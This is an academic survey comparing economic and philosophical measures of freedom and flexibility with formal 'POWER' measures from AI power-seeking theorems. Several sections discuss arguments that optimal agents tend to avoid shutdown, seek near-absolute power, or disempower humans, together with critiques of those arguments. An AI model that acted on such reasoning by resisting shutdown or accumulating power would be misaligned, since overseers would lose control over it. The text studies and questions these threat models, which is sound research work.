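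Some agents are also in the diner's position. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a theorem about an agent that must act for a while before it learns which reward function to maximize. The agent's best plan for that period trades off the average reward it collects against the POWER of the state it ends up in. If every state has the same POWER, only the average reward matters.

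Kreps published the same mathematics first, but the paper by Turner and colleagues shows no sign that they took it from him. It cites neither Kreps nor Dekel and colleagues, and the only work of economics it cites is Lionel McKenzie's 1976 paper on turnpike theory, which studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal.

### One goal for good

In Sadowski and Krishna's model, a person's tastes can change from one day to the next, but in the model of Turner and colleagues the agent keeps the same reward function forever. We therefore can't calculate a state's POWER from the POWER of the states it leads to. In the example, t₁ and t₂ each have a POWER of 1/2, but s has 2/3, because the agent can go to whichever of them is better under its reward function.

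In an environment without chance, a fixed goal also removes the value of being able to change course later, because an agent that knows its goal has no reason to revise its plan. The robot that can change rooms at every step has a POWER of 2/3, and so does s, where the choice between t₁ and t₂ is final. Being able to change course would have value if the rewards were drawn afresh at every step and the agent learned them just before moving. The robot could then still expect 2/3 at every step, but an agent at s could expect 2/3 from the next step and only 1/2 from each later one, or 7/12 overall when γ is 1/2.

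### Agents that miss their best option

Average optimal value assumes that the agent finds the best policy for whatever goal it has, and menu monotonicity requires the same assumption about later choice. Turner and colleagues point out that this assumption can give odd results. Some choice of lottery ticket would win, but we wouldn't say that a person has the power to win the lottery. They define a second version of POWER that uses the policy the agent would actually follow under each reward function.

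In their example, an agent has an enormous number of actions. In the left-hand state, half of them lead to one terminal state and half to another. In the right-hand state, one action leads to a third terminal state, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With independent, uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find the two special actions on the right. Given what it knows, it can expect 2/3 on the left and only 1/2 on the right.

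If an agent doesn't always choose optimally, adding an option can also lower its average reward. Suppose t₁ always gives a reward of 1/2 and t₂ always gives 0. An agent that picks between them with equal probability receives 1/4 on average, but would receive 1/2 in a state that led only to t₁.

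## What follows when one menu contains another, and when neither does?

For a chooser who does pick optimally, a menu that contains another is worth at least as much under every distribution of tastes. When menus hold lotteries, we can relax "contains" a little. Menu A is also at least as good as menu B if every item of B is a lottery over items of A, because an expected-utility taste never ranks a lottery above the best thing in it. In the earlier notation, B then lies in conv(A). This turns out to be the only way to guarantee the ranking:

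A is worth at least as much as B under every distribution of tastes if and only if B lies in conv(A).

We assume that there are finitely many outcomes and that both menus are closed, meaning that each includes the limit of any convergent sequence of its items. Every taste therefore has a best item on each menu.

### A taste that reverses the ranking

To prove the converse, suppose B has an item b outside conv(A). We need a taste that makes b better than everything in A.

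1. Since conv(A) is closed and convex, exactly one of its points is closest to b. Call it a*.
2. Draw a line from a* to b, and a second line through a* at right angles to the first. With more than three outcomes, the second line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart, a hyperplane.
3. No point of conv(A) lies on b's side of this boundary. If one did, we could move from a* a little way toward it, stay inside conv(A), and get closer to b.
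4. Now let utility rise in the direction from a* to b. Then b is better than a*, and a* is at least as good as anything else in conv(A).

Someone who is certain to have this taste values B more than A. For example, let A be {steak, chicken} and let B contain only a lottery with equal chances of steak, chicken and fish. The closest point to this lottery in conv(A) is an even chance of steak and chicken. Moving from that point to the lottery lowers the chances of steak and chicken by 1/6 each and raises the chance of fish by 1/3, so we can use utilities of −1 for steak, −1 for chicken and 2 for fish. B is then worth 0, and A is worth −1.

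If neither menu lies in the convex hull of the other, the argument applies in both directions, so some distributions favor A and others favor B. For example, a menu with a hundred dishes but no steak is worse than {steak} for someone who is sure to want steak. The same result holds for POWER, the expected best choice from the lotteries an agent can bring about from the next step onward. One state has at least as much POWER as another under every bounded distribution of rewards exactly when the convex hull of its lotteries contains all of the other state's lotteries. If neither state's hull contains the other's lotteries, we have to assume something about which goals are likely in order to rank the two states.

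### How often a random agent picks the more powerful branch

Tarsney considers an agent at a fork in a decision tree and asks which branch it will take if we know nothing about its goals. Each branch gives it a set of lotteries over at least three final outcomes, including all mixtures of those lotteries. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities come from a distribution with three properties:

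- Swapping the names of outcomes doesn't change the probabilities.
- Every region of possible utilities with positive volume has positive probability.
- The agent has zero probability of being indifferent among all outcomes.

Tarsney assumes that a *random agent* breaks ties at random. Its utilities for different outcomes need not be independent. Tarsney then defines four ways one branch can give more power than another, and proves how likely a random agent is to choose the more powerful branch.

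| The larger set of lotteries | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Contains the smaller set and more (*inclusion*) | More than 1/2 |
| Contains the smaller set in its interior (*interiority*) | 1 |
| Contains the smaller set and more after we relabel outcomes | At least 1/2 |
| Contains the smaller set in its interior after we relabel outcomes | More than 1/2 |

The proof for inclusion uses the separating argument above. If the larger branch has a lottery that the smaller one lacks, some taste makes that lottery strictly best, and it stays best if we change the utilities slightly. Such tastes therefore have positive probability, and no taste makes the larger branch strictly worse. Suppose one branch leads to *a* and the other offers *a* or *b*. An agent that is never indifferent between *a* and *b* strictly prefers the second branch half the time and is indifferent between the branches otherwise,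 so it takes the second branch with probability 3/4.

Interiority requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose one branch gives equal chances of *a*, *b* and *c*, while the other lets the agent choose any of the three. Unless the agent is indifferent among them, its favorite is better than the average. If its utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, the first branch is worth 0.5 and the second is worth 1. To reach the second branch, the agent would accept any risk below 50% of getting the worst outcome instead. Tarsney points out that with interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes will accept a small enough risk of this kind, while with inclusion, some agents will accept none.

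Relabelling lets us compare branches that lead to different outcomes. If we swap the names of *a* and *b*, {a} becomes {b}, a subset of {b, c}. But even a larger set may give only a 50% chance. In Tarsney's example, going up leads to one lottery, while going down offers a choice of two.

| Lottery | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

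The first lower lottery is the upper one with *a* and *b* swapped, so going down gives more power by the third definition. But compared with the upper lottery, both lower lotteries move probability from *a* to *b*. The agent goes down if it prefers *b* and up if it prefers *a*, and the two preferences are equally likely. The second lower lottery gives a higher probability of *b* to an agent that was already going down.

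Interiority after relabelling rules out such cases, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose the larger branch. Suppose one branch offers every lottery with at least a 60% chance of *a*, and the other offers only an 80% chance of *b* with 10% chances of *a* and *c*. After we swap *a* and *b*, the second branch's lottery lies inside the first branch's set. An agent that cares only about *b* still takes the second branch, which gives an 80% chance of *b*, while the first gives at most 40%. An agent that likes *a* at least as much as *b* takes the first branch, and so do some agents that slightly prefer *b*. For example, an agent with utilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 1 for *a*, *b* and *c* can get an expected utility of 0.7 from the first branch and 0.63 from the second. The agents that slightly prefer *b* but take the first branch bring its chance of being chosen above one half.

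Tarsney uses inclusion to explain why survival might be useful for many goals. A destroyed agent gets a single lottery over outcomes, and it could perhaps get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Free information has a similar advantage, since an agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have without it. But Tarsney acknowledges that inclusion and interiority rarely hold exactly, because most real choices close off some possibilities and open others.

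### Two branches that no measure can rank

Tarsney proves that no ranking of branches by power, including a numerical measure, can both compare every pair and predict what random agents choose.

The proof uses two branches, which we can describe with three outcomes. In the first, the agent eliminates one outcome and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2. In the second, it picks one outcome to receive with probability 3/5 and gets each of the other two with probability 1/5.

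| Agent's utilities | Eliminate one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that would be happy with most outcomes wants to avoid the bad one, while an agent that wants a single outcome prefers to make it more likely. Each branch treats all outcomes alike, so relabelling them changes neither menu and can't settle which branch is more powerful. A random agent will probably take the first branch if most agents are easy to please, and the second if most are hard to please. Both distributions can satisfy Tarsney's three properties. So whether we call one branch more powerful or call them equally powerful, some distribution makes the prediction wrong.

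### Counting relabellings

Turner and colleagues also compare menus by relabelling, but they start with any distribution over reward functions, even one that favors particular states. They call the set of all distributions we can make from it by changing which states get which rewards its *orbit*. If all the probability is on one reward function, the orbit consists of that function's relabellings.

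Take the menus {a} and {b, c}, where each letter is a terminal state, and a reward function that gives 1 to *a* and 0 to *b* and *c*.

| Rewards of *a*, *b*, *c* | Value of {a} | Value of {b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the options a, b and c have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, in some order. The menu {b, c} is better than {a} in two of the three ways to assign these rewards. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, {b, c} is better in one and ties in two. With three different rewards, it is better in four of the six. But if we know that a has reward 1 and that b and c have reward 0, {a} is better, even though {b, c} is better under the other two assignments of those rewards.

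The general result requires menu X to contain a relabelled copy of menu Y, where the relabelling swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest unchanged. Turner and colleagues prove that the state with menu X then has more POWER than the state with menu Y in at least as many members of any orbit as it has less.

1. Suppose Y is worth more than X under some distribution. Apply the same swaps to the distribution.
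2. The copy of Y inside X is now worth what Y was worth before, so X is worth at least that much.
3. Y is now worth what its copy was worth before. That copy was part of X, so Y is worth no more than X was.
4. Since Y used to be worth more than X, X is now worth more than Y.

Every member of the orbit that favors Y therefore has a partner that favors X. Different members have different partners, because repeating the swaps undoes them. Turner and colleagues show that if X also has a non-dominated item outside the copy, then for at least some distributions, strictly more members of the orbit favor X than favor Y.

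If relabelling the states doesn't change a distribution, its orbit has only one member. This is the case when rewards are independent and identically distributed across states. X is then worth at least as much as Y, and there is no need to count members of the orbit.

The counts compare two menus at a time, and the results for different pairs may not all hold in any single relabelling. Suppose one of six states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. Then {b, c} beats {a} in two relabellings and loses in one, and {d, e, f} beats {b, c} in three and loses in two. But no relabelling makes each menu strictly better than the next smaller one, because only one menu can contain the rewarded state.

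Turner and colleagues apply this kind of counting to shutdown. If being switched off is a terminal state, and an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward could settle in many other states by staying on, then most relabellings make it optimal to end up in one of those other states. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions would make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

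### Worth more on average, chosen less often

A state with more POWER is not always more likely to be an agent's best next step. In an example by Turner and colleagues, an agent can go north or northeast. Rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the discount rate approaches 1.

| | North | Northeast |
|---|---|---|
| POWER of the next state | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Chance that going there is optimal | 1/3 | 2/3 |

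These numbers come from a layout in which northeast is a junction leading to either of two terminal states, and north is a room where the agent can stay forever or move on to the junction. A very patient agent can therefore settle in the best of three places from the north room, but only in the better of two from the junction.

With probability 1/3, the north room is the best of the three places and the agent should go north. Otherwise it should go straight to the junction, because passing through the north room would replace one step in its favorite place with a step somewhere worse. A delay of one step barely affects a patient agent's average reward, so the north room's POWER includes almost the full value of the two places beyond the junction. But when one of those two places is best, even a small loss makes going north worse than going straight to the junction.

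The two measures can also differ because the chance of being chosen depends only on how often there is a gain, while the average also depends on the gain's size. Suppose three tastes are equally likely. One item is worth 3 under the first taste and 0 under the other two, and a second item is always worth 0.5. The first item has the higher average, but the second is the better choice under two of the three tastes. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a mean and a median.

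When one menu contains another, this conflict can't arise, because the larger menu is at least as good under every taste. Turner and colleagues also prove a counting result for the chance that an action is optimal. It applies only if the visit distributions that begin with one action contain a relabelled copy of those that begin with the other, and the agent has no third way to reach the states involved. The layout above has no such copy, because the northern routes to the terminal states take one step longer.

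### Is it trivial that power is useful?

The proofs about inclusion are so short that the definition may seem to assume the conclusion. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that if "power" means being able to pursue your ends effectively without downsides, then it is trivially useful, as birthday candles without downsides would be. If power instead means having more options, Gallow doubts that it is always useful, because a longer menu takes more effort to think about and may make other people resentful.

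Tarsney grants that the results on inclusion and interiority are elementary but argues that they are informative. The results imply that agents may accept losses or risks to gain power, and they cover more specific goals such as survival. Gallow's first definition depends on what the agent wants, but we can check whether one set of lotteries contains another without knowing the agent's goals. The point about longer menus does limit the results, which rest on the assumption that unchosen options have no downside.

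Gallow also objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the same work, Gallow considers what an agent with randomly selected desires would pursue. Gallow proves that, given any two complete plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, so it is no more likely to prefer a plan that begins by gathering resources than one that doesn't.

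A reader of the draft replied that this compares the wrong things. Suppose an agent can make small changes to the world, or first improve its technology and then make changes ten times as large. Any one plan with the improvement may be no more likely to be preferred than any one plan without it, but nearly all the best plans could begin with the improvement. The menus {a} and {b, c} show how both can be true. An agent with random utilities is as likely to prefer *a* to *b* as the reverse, but its favorite of the three is in {b, c} two times out of three. Earlier in the exchange, Gallow had said that there are two opposing biases when a first step opens up more choices, because more plans begin with that step but those plans leave somewhat more to chance. The reader designed the technology example to avoid both biases. It leaves nothing to chance, and the improvement doesn't change the number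 of available actions.

Gallow also finds that agents with random desires tend to favor choices that allow more choices later, but denies that this amounts to seeking power or survival. In one example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent that commits to a plan in advance will probably play.

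Tarsney's definitions avoid this result because they compare lotteries, not the number of later choices. The safe option leads to one outcome for certain. Every plan that starts with roulette has at least a one-in-six chance of death, so the roulette branch can't contain the safe lottery, even after relabelling. Tarsney's results therefore don't predict whether a random agent will play roulette or play safe.

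### From more options to catastrophe

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that these theorems do little to support fears that AI will disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026) develops three of that paper's objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

An agent acts on the values it has, so its behavior does not depend on how it would act under most relabellings of those values. Thorstad gives the example of someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most relabellings of the true moral values would favor one of the last three, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to do any of them.

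One can reply that relabelling describes an observer's ignorance rather than the agent's reasoning. If an observer considers all relabellings of an agent's utilities equally likely, the count becomes a probability, as it does for Tarsney's random agent. This answers the charge that relabelling is irrelevant in principle, but it doesn't show that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random, which Tarsney explicitly leaves open. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

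For a second objection, Thorstad imagines replacing an agent's shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the counting argument most reward functions favor going there. Thorstad concludes that either agents would go to Dreamland, which gives us an easy way to make them safe, or they would see that its states are all much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what they will do and we can no longer infer that they would avoid shutdown.

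The second response seems right, because duplicates of a steak add nothing to a menu's value, and a hundred dream states that the agent values equally add no more than one. The theorem still holds as a count, but many of the relabellings it counts assign very different rewards to states that no agent would plausibly value differently. We therefore have to decide which outcomes an agent could value differently before we can use the count to predict anything. Accepting this concedes much of Thorstad's point about relabelling, but it doesn't affect the point about inclusion. Dreamland contains copies of the other states, not the states themselves, so menu monotonicity never implied that an agent would prefer it.

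The remaining objection is about how strongly an agent would want power. Money is useful for most of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. An argument for catastrophe would have to show that many agents would pursue power even if doing so would permanently disempower humanity, and neither a preference for more options nor a tendency to avoid shutdown shows this. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which may seek power without trying to destroy all their competitors.

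Turner and colleagues accept part of this, since they say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Tarsney's closest reply concerns *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The menu of an agent with absolute power contains every other menu. An agent that could get any outcome with probability 0.99 would have nearly as much power. If its utilities run from 0 to 1, that position is worth at least 0.99, so the agent would give up any position worth less to reach it, unless doing so required too much sacrifice or risk.

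Tarsney adds that this may have little bearing on agents in a world with many other powerful actors, where no agent can get close to absolute power and trying to is dangerous. An increase in one agent's power also need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever any other suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly competitive once agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but leaves for future work the question of when an agent that seeks power would also try to take it from others.

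## Whose possible goals should the average cover?

Changing only the probabilities of a diner's possible tastes can reverse the ranking of two menus. Suppose one restaurant serves only steak and another serves only chicken and fish. The diner will want exactly one of the three dishes, which will give her utility 1, and the others will give her 0. If she will want steak with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2, then {steak} is worth 0.6 and {chicken, fish} is worth 0.4. If the three tastes are equally likely, the ranking reverses, because {steak} is worth 1/3 and {chicken, fish} is worth 2/3.

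When neither of two menus contains the other, which one is better can depend on the distribution of tastes. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have used menu values to measure flexibility, freedom and power, and they disagree about which tastes or goals to include.

We can compare their answers by adding a dish to the menu {steak, chicken}. The dish could be spoiled fish, which nobody would choose over the other two, or a second steak identical to the first. Neither addition seems to improve the menu.

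### The chooser's own tastes

Kreps's average covers whatever tastes explain the diner's own ranking of menus. If she sees no value in adding the spoiled fish or the second steak, neither raises the menu's value. The distribution over those tastes is the natural one for explaining her choices, although it may not be a forecast.

A person's tastes are an unreliable guide to how free she is, because they can adapt to what she is allowed to have. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. If we value his options by his new tastes, and he is certain of them, {farmer} is as good as {doctor, farmer}, so the ban has not made him less free. Most philosophers who write about freedom reject that conclusion.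 Costella argues that we can still use Bob's actual preferences if we use them to judge whether an option helps him express himself, rather than how well it satisfies him.

In 1995 Kenneth Arrow proposed expected best choice as a measure of freedom. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) quotes his view that freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences". Arrow also thought that a usable concept of freedom must let us compare any two menus. We can do this by giving each possible preference a utility function and a probability, but people who disagree about the probabilities will disagree about who is freer.

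Foster prefers to start without probabilities. A menu offers at least as much *effective freedom* as another if its best item is at least as good under every preference the person might have. This definition leaves {steak} and {chicken, fish} unranked. To rank such pairs, Foster suggests counting the dishes that a menu makes redundant, including those already on it. These are the dishes in f(x), the enlarged menu from Kreps's proof.

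Adding spoiled fish or a second steak to {steak, chicken} doesn't change this count if the list of all possible dishes stays the same, but changing that list can. Suppose the diner might rank the dishes steak, fish, chicken or chicken, fish, steak, and always puts spoiled fish last. Then {steak} makes two dishes redundant, itself and the spoiled fish, while {chicken, fish} makes three redundant. If we add five more steaks to the list, each slightly worse than the original, {steak} makes seven redundant. {chicken, fish} still makes only three redundant, because when she is in the mood for steak she would prefer any of the new steaks to fish. The ranking of the two menus has reversed, even though the menus themselves are the same.

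### Counting options and ignoring tastes

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, base their rule of counting options on three axioms about how much freedom a menu offers:

- Any two one-item menus offer the same freedom.
- A two-item menu offers more freedom than either item alone.
- Two menus compare in the same way after we add an item that neither had, or remove an item that both had.

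Only counting items satisfies all three axioms. The first axiom implies that {steak} ties with {fish}. If we add chicken to both, the third axiom implies that {steak, chicken} ties with {fish, chicken}. We can keep replacing one item at a time this way, so all menus of the same length tie. The second axiom implies that {steak, chicken} offers more freedom than {steak}, and by the third, this remains true when we add the same further items to both. Longer menus therefore always offer more freedom. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this rule a "naive principle."

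Foster finds that the first axiom is mainly responsible. Suppose we require only that a second item never reduces freedom, and that if one menu offers at least as much freedom as another, it still does after we add the same new item to both. The only rankings left count items up to some limit and ignore any beyond it, so all menus tie if the limit is one.

Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores their quality. In an example that Foster bases on Sen's work, one menu has three options that everyone considers great, terrific and wonderful, and another has three that everyone considers bad, awful and dismal. Counting ranks the two menus equally. The count also rises by one whether we add spoiled fish or a second steak to a menu.

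Foster gives another example in which expected best choice reproduces a count of options, and it shows what we assume about tastes when we count. Suppose every ranking of the options is equally likely, and an option's utility is the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself. With three options and no ties, a single option is worth 2 on average, any two are worth 8/3, and all three are worth 3. To get this result for a list that includes spoiled fish, we have to assume that the diner is as likely to prefer spoiled fish to steak as the reverse. If the list includes two identical steaks, we have to assume that she will strictly prefer one of them.

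Foster defends counting options only for an observer who knows nothing about them except how many there are. Some economists rank menus by their best item and count items only to break ties, but then adding spoiled fish to a menu still raises its ranking. Foster thinks such combinations are ad hoc without an account of why unchosen options have value.

### Tastes a reasonable person might have

Nehring and Puppe's viewpoints can include any preference that a person could reasonably have, and Robert Sugden also proposed measuring freedom by such preferences. This gives the ranking most philosophers want in Bob's case. It is reasonable to want to be a doctor, so {doctor, farmer} is better than {farmer} whatever Bob now thinks. Spoiled fish adds nothing if no reasonable preference ranks it first, and a second steak adds nothing if reasonable people don't care which of two identical steaks they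 get.

*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson, 2020) also connects the value of freedom to what rational people could want. According to Gustafsson, if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, it must have some of this value whenever rational people may differ about which option is best.

It is hard to say which preferences are reasonable. Costella lists several proposed standards, including the preferences someone may have in the future, those of her social group, and those held by a large enough share of society. None has won general agreement. Binder tried to avoid this problem in 2019 by starting from each person's own deeper values. Suppose Bob cares about helping people and about working outdoors. Being a doctor ranks highest by the first value and being a farmer by the second, but being a telemarketer ranks last by both. Every ranking with telemarketer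 last is then reasonable for Bob. Costella objects that people may not know how their options rank by each of their values, and that an observer would find this even harder to discover.

Even if we agreed on which preferences are reasonable, we would still need to know how much weight to give each. For example, we can't tell whether {steak} is better than {chicken, fish} just from knowing that it is reasonable to want any one of the three.

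Social contract theory, which is about what rules people with different values could all accept, gives a reason to average over a narrower set of possible goals. Someone who knows that her values may change has a selfish reason to accept rules that keep options open, even options she doesn't want now. But she has to give something up to keep them open, and she has no selfish reason to do that for a life she could never want or never have. We might therefore include only futures that she could recognize as her own, given her deeper values, and that she could actually reach. The probability that she will want such an option, multiplied by her loss if she can't have it, must also exceed what she gives up to keep it open.

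If we count only the careers Bob can reach under present law, the ban on medical schools removes medicine from the set, and with it the grounds for objecting to the ban. We therefore need to include careers he could reach after changes to the law that he and others have good reason to accept. The other condition is less of a problem, because even after adapting, Bob probably still cares about helping people and so can recognize medicine as a life he might want. But if the government had also changed his deeper values, the ban would again seem to do him no harm.

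### Ignorance as symmetry

None of these answers helps an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals. Tarsney, and Turner and colleagues in some of their results, represent such ignorance by assuming that relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the probabilities. *Neutral freedom and freedom as control* (Sher 2020) makes the same assumption to measure human freedom. It adds a *neutrality* axiom to those of Dekel and colleagues: if we swap the names of outcomes throughout a menu, the new menu is as good as the old one. A ranking that satisfies all the axioms orders menus by their expected best choice under a symmetric distribution of tastes.

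Sher calls someone with such a ranking a *neutral judge* and asks when all neutral judges agree. They all find one menu at least as good as another exactly when, for any given utilities, the first menu's average value over all relabellings of those utilities is at least as high as the second's. Turner and colleagues count the relabellings under which each menu does better, while Sher averages each menu's value across them.

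Neutral judges can still disagree. In one of Sher's examples, the first judge expects to want only one of three outcomes and considers each equally likely to be the wanted one. The second expects to be happy with two of them and considers each equally likely to be the unwanted one. Sher's figures fit the following two menus.

| Judge's utilities, in some order | Choose *a* or *b* for certain | Choose one outcome to get with probability 7/9, with 1/9 for each of the others |
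|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 7/9 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 8/9 |

The judges disagree because knowing nothing about which outcomes someone will want doesn't determine how many she will want. No measure could rank Tarsney's two branches for the same reason.

When there are only two outcomes, all neutral judges agree, ranking menus by how far the person can change the probability of one outcome. Suppose a committee of three decides by majority, and two of its members vote by tossing coins. The proposal passes with probability 3/4 if the third member votes yes and 1/4 if she votes no. The difference of 1/2 is also the probability that her vote decides the result. This is her *Banzhaf power*, a standard measure of voting power, and Sher proves that the consensus of neutral judges coincides with it.

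Like counting, neutrality implies that the menu {suffering} offers as much freedom as {bliss}. One could accept this, since neither menu offers a choice. But neutrality also implies that replacing bliss with suffering in a longer menu never changes how much freedom it offers, which Sher acknowledges is harder to accept. For the same reason, a neutral judge can't treat spoiled fish as worse than steak.

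Symmetry also has the same trouble with duplicates as Dreamland. When the three tastes were equally likely, {chicken, fish} was worth more than {steak}. But if the steak restaurant serves three identical steaks and we list each as a separate outcome, the diner is equally likely to want any of the five. The steak restaurant is then worth 3/5 and the other 2/5.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

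Heitzig and Potham want to give AI systems the objective of increasing human power. The AI in their model, which they call the robot, doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. It works out how well each person could attain each of many possible goals. In Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and again in Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the diner has eaten steak. Her power is

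I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where the sum runs over her possible goals g.

C(g) measures how well she can attain goal g. In the simplest cases, it is the probability that she succeeds if g is her goal. In the 2026 version, C(g) is also lower if success takes longer. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend setting it to 2.

The 2026 paper derives the formula from seven axioms, which narrow it down in stages.

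| What the axioms require | What follows |
|---|---|
| The names of the goals don't matter. Power rises continuously with each C(g). A goal that she can attain equally well in two situations doesn't affect how they compare. A goal she can't reach adds nothing. | Power is an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal. |
| Power rises if a goal that is already easier to attain becomes easier still and a harder one becomes harder by the same amount. | Each term is a strictly convex function of C(g). |
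| Reducing every C(g) by the same percentage in two situations doesn't change how they compare. | Each term is proportional to C(g)^ζ, with ζ above 1. |
| If two environments don't affect each other, her power in both together is the sum of her power in each. | Power is the logarithm of the sum. |

The second row is the least familiar. Heitzig and Potham defend it by saying that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes is more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. The next table shows what this implies when ζ is 2 and each goal is a single final outcome, as the 2025 version allows.

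| The person's situation | Sum of C(g)² | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses between two certain outcomes | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Chooses between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 0 |
| Gets one certain outcome | 1 | 0 |
| Gets a coin toss between two outcomes | 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 | −1 |

If ζ were 1 and the person always chose optimally, the sum would be the number of goals times an expected best choice in which every goal is equally likely and gives utility 1 if attained. The logarithm doesn't affect how her situations rank. But when ζ is 2, the ranking violates Dekel and colleagues' independence axiom. Two certain outcomes each give 0 bits, so independence requires a coin toss between them to give 0 bits too, but it gives −1. Menu monotonicity still holds as long as she chooses optimally, because a new option can't lower her best chance of attaining any goal.

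Heitzig and Potham don't assume that she chooses optimally. In the 2025 paper she sometimes acts from habit or makes mistakes, and the 2026 paper allows any model of how people with a given goal behave. They include these limits deliberately, to give the robot a reason to inform people and help them think.

Whether a duplicate option adds power depends on the list of goals. If the possible goals are eating steak and eating chicken, someone who can order either has 1 bit of power. She still has 1 bit if she can also order a second, identical steak, because either steak satisfies the goal of eating steak. If each steak is a separate goal, she has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

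Spoiled fish is harder to deal with. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham recommend a list in which every possible course of events satisfies exactly one goal. Spoiled fish must then either have its own goal, which raises her power, or share one with another dish. The formula can treat spoiled fish as equivalent to chicken but not as worse. The 2026 paper lets goals overlap and requires only that every state belong to at least one. We could then put spoiled fish under a general goal such as eating dinner. She can attain that goal with any dish, so spoiled fish would add nothing to her power.

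Adding spoiled fish to the menu might even reduce her power. Suppose she orders it by mistake one time in ten. Her chance of getting the dish she wants then falls from 1 to 0.9. With the three goals of eating steak, eating chicken and eating dinner, the sum falls from 3 to 0.9² + 0.9² + 1 = 2.62.

A robot that might guess people's goals wrongly benefits from not needing to know them. But someone still has to list the possible goals, and every goal on the list counts equally. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have. It would then be closer to a list of common human preferences than to one that assumes complete ignorance of what people want.

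A robot that serves many people must also decide how much each person's power counts. Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people who have little power. Suppose two people can each choose between two goals they are certain to reach, or one can choose among four such goals while the other has only one. Their total power is 2 bits in both cases. In the simplest version of Heitzig and Potham's rule, the robot adds up the reciprocals of each person's number of goals and prefers a lower total. It gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 in the first case and 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 in the second, so it prefers the equal division.

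### Measuring power without a distribution

Oberman (2026), *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects to averaging over possible goals at all. Oberman studies an AI that can only give advice and a person who follows more and more of it as she comes to rely on it. To show that she loses power, Oberman sets out several conditions for a definition of power. It must not depend on a distribution over reward functions, because the person has only one utility function and because critics have identified the distribution as the weak point of theorems about power-seeking. It must also measure "steering, not luck", meaning how far someone can change what happens, not how good the available outcomes already are.

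Turner and colleagues' POWER fails both conditions. Suppose a state leads only to an outcome whose reward is 0.9 under every reward function in the distribution. That state has a POWER of 0.9, although it gives the agent no choice. A state that lets the agent choose between two outcomes with independent, uniform rewards has a POWER of only 2/3.

We could try to remove luck by measuring only what the agent gains by choosing after it learns its goal. That gain is 0 in the first state and 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 in the second. But it would fall to 0 if we gave the second agent a third outcome that was always at least as good as the other two, so this measure violates menu monotonicity. A symmetric distribution handles luck better, because it gives every menu with a single lottery the same value. But it is still a distribution over goals, so it fails Oberman's first condition. Heitzig and Potham's formula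 also counts something other than steering. It assigns more power to a person with one certain outcome than to a person with one coin toss, and as much as to a person who can choose between two coin tosses.

Oberman instead starts from the set of futures an agent can bring about, described by visit distributions that also record the agent's actions. One state gives at least as much power as another if its set contains the other's. This is the comparison that holds under every distribution of tastes. It can't rank {steak} against {chicken, fish}, because neither menu contains the other. It also ranks a menu higher when we add spoiled fish, or a second steak that counts as a separate outcome, because some conceivable utility function would favor the addition.

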